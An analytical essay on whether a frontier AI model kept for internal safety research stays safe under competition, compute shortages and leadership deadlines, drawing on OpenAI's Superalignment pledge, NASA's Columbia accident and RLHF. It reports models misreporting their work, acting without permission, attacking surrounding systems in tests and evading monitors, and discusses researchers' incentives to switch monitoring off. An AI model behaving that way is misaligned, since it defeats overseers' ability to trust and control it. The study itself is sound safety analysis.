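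Appendix A of the policy contains promises that depend on what competitors do. The most demanding applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The stronger company in the two-company example behaves similarly, using its advantage for safety until the advantage runs out.

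If every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, and to delay its own work until it can. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay its work. Under the appendix, Anthropic can also pause in other circumstances.

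These promises cover unsold models. They refer to development as well as deployment, and elsewhere in the policy Anthropic uses "deployed" for models that only its staff can use. A restricted model could therefore trigger a delay, and the delay could apply to the safety team's use of it.

It is harder to tell whether the promises apply yet. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's pace is close to a doubling, but the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to show whether progress has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that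 Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

Even if a model qualified, Anthropic would need a significant lead before the most demanding promise applied. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call", although insiders widely thought Anthropic was ahead in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. Companies add to this problem when they keep their best models to themselves, because competitors cannot test them. Secrecy may make teams more cautious in a mathematical model of the race, but it also makes it harder for a real company to establish that it is far enough ahead to slow down.

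### Spending a lead on safety

A company with a lead doesn't have to use it to get further ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, who now works at METR, made this choice central to a set of plans published in 2025, when Greenblatt was at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The plans, labelled A to E, correspond to decreasing amounts of political and corporate will to prevent AI systems from taking control:

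- **Plan A:** A strong international agreement largely ends the race and allows years of slower development.
- **Plan B:** The US government treats extra time for its own companies as a national security priority.
- **Plan C:** There is little help from government, but the leading company spends much of its lead, a matter of months, on safety.
- **Plan D:** The leading company is unwilling to do that, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can with limited resources.
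- **Plan E:** Even that small group is missing or has almost no influence.

Greenblatt thinks the risk rises from each plan to the next. A restricted model fits Plan C well, since the company would be giving its strongest tool to the people working on safety and accepting slower progress elsewhere. The small group in Plan D would benefit from such a model even more, because it has few other resources. But the company's leaders in Plan D don't take the danger seriously enough to give up much speed, so they probably wouldn't keep the model from everyone else.

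Pachocki wants companies to slow down voluntarily, and expects this to become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also commits OpenAI to hold off on further scaling on its own if necessary. OpenAI's pauses in August and September make that commitment more credible.

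Yet Pachocki also says that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, the company reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of their own. Someone can consistently believe that everyone should slow down and that slowing down alone would be bad, but they will find it hard to keep a restriction that holds their company back while a rival catches up.

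Shared standards would make it easier for a company to raise its safety level. In the earlier example, two companies have abilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If a regulator required a safety level of at least 0.5 from both, the weaker company's speed would be at most 0.3. The stronger one could then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.7 and still win, which would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 30%. The waiting period Amodei recommends would work similarly if it became law, because it would then bind every company. As Patel describes the proposal, the wait could also become much longer over time.

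A company that acts alone in restricting its strongest model gets no such help. It can probably keep the restriction while it is clearly ahead, or while its other teams have models that are nearly as good. If a competitor catches up and uses its own best model for everything, the pressure to lift the restriction will be strong, even if neither company sells anything.

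## Competition for compute between teams

A restricted model uses the same kinds of chips as its developer's other work, and chips running a safety experiment can't also serve customers or help train the next model. The second premise of the argument for restriction is that a model kept for safety research takes few resources from the rest of the company. If it takes many, other teams will want the chips back, and the safety team will have to cut back, perhaps on safeguards.

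### What else the chips could do

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense, and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That is a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute. The chips that served customers must have earned more than this average, because some of the compute went to research and training, which earn nothing until later.

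Moving a chip from customers to the safety team costs the company that much only if customers are waiting for it, as they generally were in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in June that "there just is not going to be enough compute in the world" to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, came to a similar view, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). They estimated that the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) the world's chips can process was growing three- to fourfold a year. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, though the two are hard to compare.

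A company that stopped selling AI models could still rent its chips to rivals. SpaceX, which develops its own AI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. A developer that kept all its models to itself would therefore still give up rental income whenever it used its chips for safety research.

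Demand could also fall. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $542 billion on future compute and infrastructure, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. In a slump, some chips might sit idle, and lending them to the safety team would cost almost nothing. But the company would also look for savings, including among the engineers who maintain sandboxes and answer alerts.

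How much other teams give up depends on how much compute the safety team needs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the current rate, a safety team with 1% of the budget could spend about $400 million a year, almost as much as the whole company spent in 2023. Other teams would hardly notice losing that much, but they would certainly notice losing 20%, or about $8 billion a year.

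A few dozen people typing questions into a model would need much less than 1% of the compute. But researchers increasingly direct AI agents that work for hours on their own. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. A safety team with similar tools could use a lot of compute without hiring anyone, so the number of users is a poor guide to how much compute a restricted model would use.

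The safety team's closest competitors for chips may be other researchers. Based on reporting by The Information, Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for the compute that served its customers, so research and development made up about 60% of the total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs behind its released models, based on what those runs would have cost at cloud prices. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

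These figures are a year or two old, and both companies have grown a lot since. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show about $19 billion of research and development spending out of $34 billion in total, according to Financial Times figures cited in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The $19 billion covers more than compute. None of these breakdowns lists safety separately. Experiments on detecting sabotage and on improving a model's coding both count as research, and both may need the same cluster in the same week. If Anthropic had stopped selling models in 2025, its research teams would still have had to divide up $4.1 billion of compute, and the company would have lost revenue that helped pay for it.

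### Who decides

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter in 2024. Between reviews, researchers could request "flex" compute for new projects. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, were among the executives involved in those decisions.

OpenAI's leadership has changed since then. Murati left in 2024. Brockman told reporters in July 2026 that he had been "very focused" on compute and model execution the year before, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). That same month, Fidji Simo stepped down as head of applications and Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety, Fortune (2026) reported. A safety team that persuaded one group of executives to give it chips may have to persuade their successors too.

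In an April 2026 interview with Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman explained why OpenAI was concentrating on its GPT models despite real progress with Sora, its video model. He said two separate lines of models are "very hard to sustain in a world where there is limited compute". A restricted model need not be a separate line, because safety researchers mostly want to study the kind of model the company is already building. But if they wanted to keep training it in a different direction, Brockman's argument would count against doing so.

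OpenAI also has a general argument for putting products first. Gizmodo described a "compute flywheel" diagram published by the company, in which more compute leads to better products, which lead to more revenue. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that growth pays for research, infrastructure and safety. A product manager could therefore tell the safety team that customers pay for its chips too. This is reasonable, since a company needs income to buy many chips. But the argument favours products in every budget discussion, because sales appear in the next quarter's accounts, while a safety result may take years to prove useful.

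Anthropic has built software that uses its compute more efficiently by assigning jobs to different chips across its cloud providers, but someone still has to choose which jobs come first. Forlini reports that Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and compete with it, could prioritise their own needs. A shortage that begins outside the company could therefore reduce the safety team's share of compute.

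### The Superalignment pledge

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety research began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up that researcher's work. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

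The announcement was ambiguous about who would get the compute. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduced the team and dedicated the 20% to "this effort". Further down, OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and added that it expected many teams to contribute.

The schedule was unclear too. One person familiar with the team told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

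The pledge was also for a share of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, while the company's total kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled its total every year, which is roughly how fast Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute spending has grown. Even on the generous reading, the team would get 20 units a year, which would be 20% of the total in the first year, about 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth.

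Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work in the company.

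A few days later, Kahn published an account based on six unnamed people familiar with the team. They said the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, yet executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute. They also said that McGrew delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

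Five of the sources said the compute shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortages had been there from the start. The team's compute depended heavily on one person's standing if the five are right, but if the other source is right, even the chief scientist's support had not been enough.

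OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and described an approach to safety that put more weight on testing models under development. That summer, OpenAI described the pledge differently to US senators, writing that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company over several years and that it was still keeping the commitment.

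The original announcement supports this reading only in part. OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, but specifically to aligning superintelligence. It described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as existing work, separate from what the new team would do. Counting all of OpenAI's safety work towards the 20% makes the pledge much easier to meet. But the four years run until July 2027, so in 2024 OpenAI could still have met the pledge as literally worded by providing most of the compute at the end.

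An April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, gives a more specific figure. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

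The 1% to 2% figure is a share of all OpenAI's compute, whereas the pledge was a share of the compute it had in July 2023. If the total had tripled by the time the sources were describing, 1% to 2% of it would equal 3% to 6% of the July 2023 amount. That is far below 20% a year, but close to the 5% a year that the team thought the pledge might mean. So the figure is strong evidence that the team got much less than most people would have expected from the announcement, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the exact terms.

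The pledge, the end of the team and Leike's complaint about compute are on the public record. The evidence for the refused requests and the percentages is what unnamed people remember, and some of them feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Two publications reported similar accounts two years apart, which makes the story more credible, although some of the same people may have spoken to both.

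The Superalignment team had no customers, but if its members were right about where the better chips went, it still felt commercial pressure because it shared a budget with teams that did have customers. A restricted model would be in the same position at any company that still sold its other models. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the team responded by weakening the safeguards on its own experiments.

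### How a shortage reaches the safeguards

If monitoring adds 20% to the compute that experiments use, the average OpenAI reported in August 2026, each unit of research uses 1.2 units of compute. A safety team with 10 units of compute a month then gets 10 ÷ 1.2, or about 8.3, units of research, and the other 1.7 units of compute go to monitoring. The team would get 10 units of research, a fifth more, if it switched monitoring off, and about 9.1 if it monitored only half of its work.

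A small budget makes the saving from switching off monitoring more valuable, but not larger in percentage terms, since a team with 1,000 units would gain the same fifth. Suppose a team has four projects worth doing this month, and each needs 2.5 units of research. With 10 units of compute and full monitoring, it can finish three projects and a third of the fourth. Without monitoring, it can finish all four. If the team had 12 units, it could finish and monitor all four, and would have no reason to switch off monitoring until it had a fifth project worth doing.

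Teams could be most tempted to switch off monitoring in the experiments that need it most, because doing so would save the most compute. A study of the internal activity of a model that has no tools may need little monitoring. An experiment in which a helpful-only model attacks a simulated network should probably have much more than average. If monitoring increased the compute needed for that experiment by 50%, 10 units of compute would cover only 6.7 units of research, and switching monitoring off would raise output by half.

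Safety researchers may be tempted to save compute by cutting monitoring, even though they know well why the monitors are there. They may be confident that they understand the risks of their own experiments, and the compute they save would go to more safety research. A researcher could sincerely believe that finishing a fourth project would prevent more harm than monitoring the other three. This reasoning would be especially persuasive in Ryan Greenblatt's Plan D, where a small group of concerned employees works with few resources.

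There is no direct evidence that a safety team has reasoned this way. It isn't clear whether a shortage of compute explains why the tests behind the Hugging Face attack ran unmonitored.

A company can also make monitoring compulsory instead of leaving the decision to the team. OpenAI has done this for its strongest models, so researchers there can't turn monitoring off to save compute. They could still ask for a monitor that uses less compute or examines fewer actions in detail, or move an experiment to an older model that the rule doesn't cover. An older model is probably less dangerous, so moving the experiment may be reasonable, but a team that did this often would get little benefit from having the strongest model reserved for it.

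### Whether a guaranteed share would help

A company could try to prevent all this by guaranteeing its safety team a fixed share of compute. The team would no longer need an influential leader to argue for it every quarter, and refusing it that share would clearly break a rule. The priority that OpenAI gave safety work in August 2026 applied to the order in which projects resumed. It didn't guarantee the safety teams a fixed share, and it doesn't show how much compute they had.

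The Superalignment case shows that the value of a compute commitment depends on its terms. A share of a company's current compute grows as the company does, but a share of the compute it had on a fixed date soon becomes a trivial part of the total. The type of chip also matters. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of its shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster, according to Epoch AI. A team with a fifth of a company's chips could have much less than a fifth of the company's computing power if the team's chips were all old.

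The company would also have to define safety work. If it monitored everything its models did, with OpenAI's average overhead, monitoring would take up about 17% of the compute used to run and monitor the models. By counting this as safety work, the company could come close to meeting a 20% pledge for that part of its compute while giving its safety researchers almost nothing.

Even a generous and well-defined share of compute would leave the incentive in the worked example in place, because monitoring would still use compute that the team could use for research. The incentive disappears only if the team has enough compute for every project it thinks worthwhile, which may never happen with agents that can keep proposing and running experiments.

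Giving monitoring its own compute budget would work better. The company could give the team 10 units to use only for research and supply the 2 units for monitoring from a central budget. The team would then gain nothing by switching the monitors off. The manager of the central budget could still be tempted to cut monitoring, but would have to do it openly, whereas a researcher could do it by changing a setting. The company would also have to provide 12 units instead of 10.

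The more compute the safety team has for its restricted model, the more other teams give up. If it had 1% of a large developer's compute, other teams would lose little by leaving it alone, but it might run short and start cutting back on monitoring. With 20%, it would have less need to cut back, but the company's other researchers would see billions of dollars' worth of chips running a model they weren't allowed to use. They might first ask for the chips when the safety team wasn't using them, and later ask for the model as well.

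## Deadlines set by leadership

Safety researchers can run short of time as well as compute. The first premise of the argument for restriction is that pressure to cut a model's safeguards comes from selling it. A launch date, when customers are due to get a model, is the clearest example. But company leaders also set other deadlines. A research target is a date by which they have said the company's research will reach a certain result. A safety deadline is a date by which researchers must finish some safety work because more capable models are coming, from their own company or others.

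A model restricted to internal safety research has no launch date, but a research target could still put pressure on its safeguards if the company relied on the model to meet it. A safety deadline would affect this model more than it would affect most others, because it does only safety work.

### Launch dates

Launch dates have shortened safety tests before. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and two months later the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and sent out invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months in the past. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more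 efficient. That may be true, and a shorter test isn't always worse. But a tester who notices something odd on the fifth day of a one-week schedule can't investigate it properly unless someone agrees to delay the launch.

OpenAI did move launch dates in 2026. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in its Astra model, and it announced this the next day. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. The company had just ended a two-week pause in training that followed the Hugging Face incident. It halted any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but Axios reported that it still planned to release the model eventually.

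On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organisations got access first, and paying subscribers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

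OpenAI cancelled the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, days or weeks before it was due in October, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model could do more without help than its predecessor, but it did worse on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the launch announcement, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests.

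The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that safeguards can hold against a deadline. OpenAI gave up a launch that was almost ready because of its own test results. At the time, the company had been releasing models "at breakneck speed", according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Its rivals Anthropic, Meta and Google had all announced updates to their leading models in the week that GPT-6 Astra came out.

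The record for GPT-6 Astra is more mixed. Tests based on the Hugging Face incident tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better alignment, so the extra weeks in August probably explain only part of it. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious but released the model, partly because Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break restrictions.

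A company with no launch planned could have spent the autumn on that problem before letting many people use the model. It's hard to say whether OpenAI would have. *Path to Astra* mentions delays to parts of the release but gives no original date, so the length of the delays is unclear. Most likely, OpenAI put off the launch when a test showed that a model had clearly got worse, and the schedule had more influence on decisions that were harder to judge, such as how much loss of monitoring to accept.

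Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, published in August, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than any fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing for expected stock market listings, which could shorten or lengthen these efforts. Investors like to see new products before they buy shares, but they also don't want a company's models to break into other people's computers shortly before the sale.

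Freedman also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. This kind of pressure for safeguards doesn't depend on customers, so it could protect a restricted model too, provided the researchers know how the company is treating the model.

Removing the launch date would therefore help a restricted model, but it would also remove an occasion for checking it. Before a product goes on sale, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. A safety team could use an internal model for months without anyone making a similar decision, unless the company schedules one. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its models to be developed safely whether they stay internal or go on sale.

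### Research targets

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's Altman promised an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Next Web. These are the company's two best-known research targets, and neither has anything to do with customers. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. To build it, the company was combining its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

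In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met the target for the intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000. Agents still needed a lot of help with longer work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

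Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that by November 2026 agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks for the software that runs models. Developing an automated researcher by March 2028, 16 months later, would take rapid progress, though progress in 2026 was rapid.

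The intern target did not stop OpenAI from halting training in July and August, when the target date was only weeks away. The company also had some freedom over what counted as success, because it wrote the definition and did the measuring itself. The phrase "well-defined research tasks under human direction" covers a wide range of ability. Executives who can interpret a target generously have less reason to hurry their staff than executives who have promised customers a product on a particular day.

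A company can also absorb a restriction by moving work to models that the restriction doesn't cover. OpenAI's own figures show that researchers did this with much of their work after 7 August, when Astra had to move to more secure computers. Over the next week, reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

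This mostly helps protect the safeguards on a restricted model. A research target applies to a whole organisation, and if other teams can pursue it with other models, they have less reason to demand changes to the restricted one. It also makes the restriction less likely to slow the company down. But the substitution works only while the other models are good enough. If OpenAI were behind schedule in late 2027 and its best model were reserved for the safety team, using that model more widely would be an obvious way for the executives who had announced the March 2028 date to catch up.

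The target could also apply to the model while it is still restricted. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work on alignment as well as on deep learning, the method behind today's models. A company could ask its safety team to build the alignment part of such a system with a restricted model. The team would then have to meet a public deadline set by the chief executive, even though the model has no customers.

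### Safety deadlines

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. The researchers no longer had to get Astra ready for October, but they now had to understand what had gone wrong with it before its successors arrived. The Superalignment team's four-year limit had been a deadline of this kind from the start.

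A safety deadline may be harder to move than a launch date, because Altman can postpone a launch but doesn't control when a competitor or a criminal group will have a model as good at hacking as Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Pachocki spoke at an August briefing of "an incredible feeling of urgency", in part to prepare for similar development outside the company. In October OpenAI described a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give the people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. If that's right, a defensive tool finished three months late could arrive after the attacks have begun.

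Deadlines set by leadership could weaken safeguards. Suppose a safety team has 60 working days before its company starts training the next model. Each experiment takes 10 days, including three for an engineer to check the sandbox. The team can finish six experiments in that time, or eight if it skips the checks. As with monitoring when compute is short, its members might skip the checks to do more safety research. The same people would probably be much less receptive to a product manager who wanted to skip the checks to please customers.

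The company could remove this incentive by making the next model wait for the research. If it agreed not to start training until the team had finished all eight experiments, the team could take 80 days and do every check. OpenAI proposed something similar on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, the training date depends on the evidence. However, the managers waiting to train the next model would still want the team to hurry, and the rule would not affect deadlines imposed by other companies or attackers.

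### The Columbia accident

Deadlines can contribute to an accident even in an organisation that isn't trying to sell anything, as they did at NASA, the US space agency. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. In the first volume of its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident, and included schedule pressure among the organisational causes.

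NASA was due to launch Node 2, the module that would complete the core of the US part of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The White House and Congress were unhappy with the station's cost, and the Board described NASA as being on probation with them. If the agency couldn't keep to its schedule and budget, the station might never grow beyond that core. Headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to the launch. The Board found that the schedule had no margin for unforeseen problems.

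In October 2002, foam from the same area of the tank hit a booster on another shuttle flight. NASA had classified earlier known cases of foam loss from that area as in-flight anomalies, a formal category for problems that need resolving. This time managers only asked for an analysis, and two more shuttles launched before it was finished, the second of which was Columbia. The Board concluded that the countdown to Node 2 "may have begun to influence managers' decisions", including the one about the October foam strike. While Columbia was in orbit, managers worried about how the foam strike on Columbia might affect the launch schedule.

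Columbia was on a research mission and wasn't carrying anything to the space station, but it depended on the same managers, engineers and type of fuel tank as the station flights. Admitting that the foam was dangerous would have delayed all of them. A restricted model could be in a similar position. Suppose its safety team finds a flaw in the sandbox that the whole company uses. Reporting the flaw might stop a product launch and a large training run, so people with no interest in the restricted model would have a reason to hope that the flaw was minor.

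The Board's finding is enough to reject the strong form of the first premise, that a deadline creates pressure only if customers are waiting for the result. Needing the approval of the politicians who funded it was enough to put NASA under pressure. The finding is weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because the Board was explaining a single accident in hindsight and wrote only that the schedule "may" have influenced the decision about the October strike. NASA also relied on private contractors to prepare the shuttles, so commercial interests weren't entirely absent.

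An AI company's deadlines should be easier to manage than NASA's were. Politicians who could cut NASA's funding backed the Node 2 date, whereas Altman chose the March 2028 date and can change it with some embarrassment. The station's modules had to launch in a certain order, so one late flight delayed the rest, but most safety experiments can run a month late without delaying anything else. A developer can also switch off a restricted model when something looks wrong, while the shuttle's managers still had to bring a crew home from orbit.

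In other respects the AI company is in a worse position than NASA, which had no rival close to finishing a space station first. NASA was also a public agency, and after the accident an independent board spent months examining its emails and meetings and published its findings. If a deadline led a company to neglect the safeguards on a model that no outsider had used, there might be no such investigation, particularly if nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

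## Where safety research ends and capability research begins

A safety team with enough compute and no deadline still has to choose tasks for its restricted model. The third premise of the argument for restriction is that those tasks stay within safety research. If this work also makes the company's other models more capable, managers elsewhere in the company will want more of it, sooner, and the restricted model's safeguards will be in their way.

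A company could define safety research by who does it and give accounts only to the safety team. This rule would be easy to enforce, but the team could use the model for anything, including writing product code. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety by association" for a similar habit in the wider field, where people tend to count work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

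The company could instead judge each task by its purpose. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period does this by ruling out research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. A reviewer can apply such a rule before the work starts. But a task sincerely meant to improve safety can still make a model more capable, and a researcher who wants approval will naturally describe the task in terms of safety.

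The company could also count a task as safety research only if it uses the results to make models behave as intended or to limit harm. This rule comes closest to addressing the actual worry, but nobody knows at the start how a result will be used. The rule also misses indirect effects, such as when a new alignment test makes the company confident enough to start its next big training run sooner.

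### Four hard cases

Suppose a company trains a coding model using a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the coding model learns to give high-scoring ones. The reward model mistakenly gives full marks to code that cheats to pass the tests. A safety researcher uses the restricted model to find and repair this flaw. The coding model then cheats less and writes more code that works, so the same repair makes it both safer and more capable. The company will want to use the repaired reward model for its next product, and it should, because otherwise it would be selling a model that cheats.

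Evaluations written for safety research can later be used to make models more capable. A safety team might write 500 tasks to test whether a model can do AI research by itself, because the company wants a warning before that happens. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks with automatic scoring, so six months later another team could use these to train the next model to do research, even if that team had never used the restricted model.

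*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes an "evaluation prompt" that instructs Claude Opus 4.5 to criticise another model's plans for alignment experiments. The aim is to train that model to write better plans, each for an experiment one person could finish in about a week. The skill of choosing a good first experiment is presumably useful in capability research too.

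A third kind of task is speeding up training code that every team shares. The safety team might want this only to run more experiments. But if it uses 1% of the company's training compute, and the new code cuts everyone's training costs by 10%, other teams get 99% of the saving. A reviewer judging the task by its purpose could reasonably call it either safety or capability research. The safety team could keep the faster code to itself, but its colleagues would probably find that absurd.

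A company may have an agent that it can't sell because it sometimes deletes customers' files. The safety team uses the restricted model to build a monitor that blocks these deletions. The agent is no more capable than before, and the company uses the monitor only to limit harm, but it can now sell the agent. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra went from internal use to the released version in much the same way.

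If the safety team does all four tasks, the definitions give these answers:

| Task | By user | By purpose | By use of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a reward model | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed if the repair also makes a product more capable |
| Writing an evaluation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until someone trains on it |
| Speeding up shared training code | Allowed | Unclear | Not allowed if other teams use the code |
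| Building a monitor | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, although it makes a product possible |

Judging research by its results would stop the most capability research, but it would also stop the company from putting some safety repairs into the models people use, which would defeat much of the point of having a safety team. Judging research by its purpose is more practical, but it lets through a good deal of work that also helps the company compete.

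### From alignment research to chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of a safety project that became central to a product. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognise but find hard to specify. They connected this difficulty to concerns that AI systems' objectives would not match human values. Leike later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

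In their experiments, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices. It gave each clip a total reward, A or B, and the predicted probability that the person would prefer the first clip was

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

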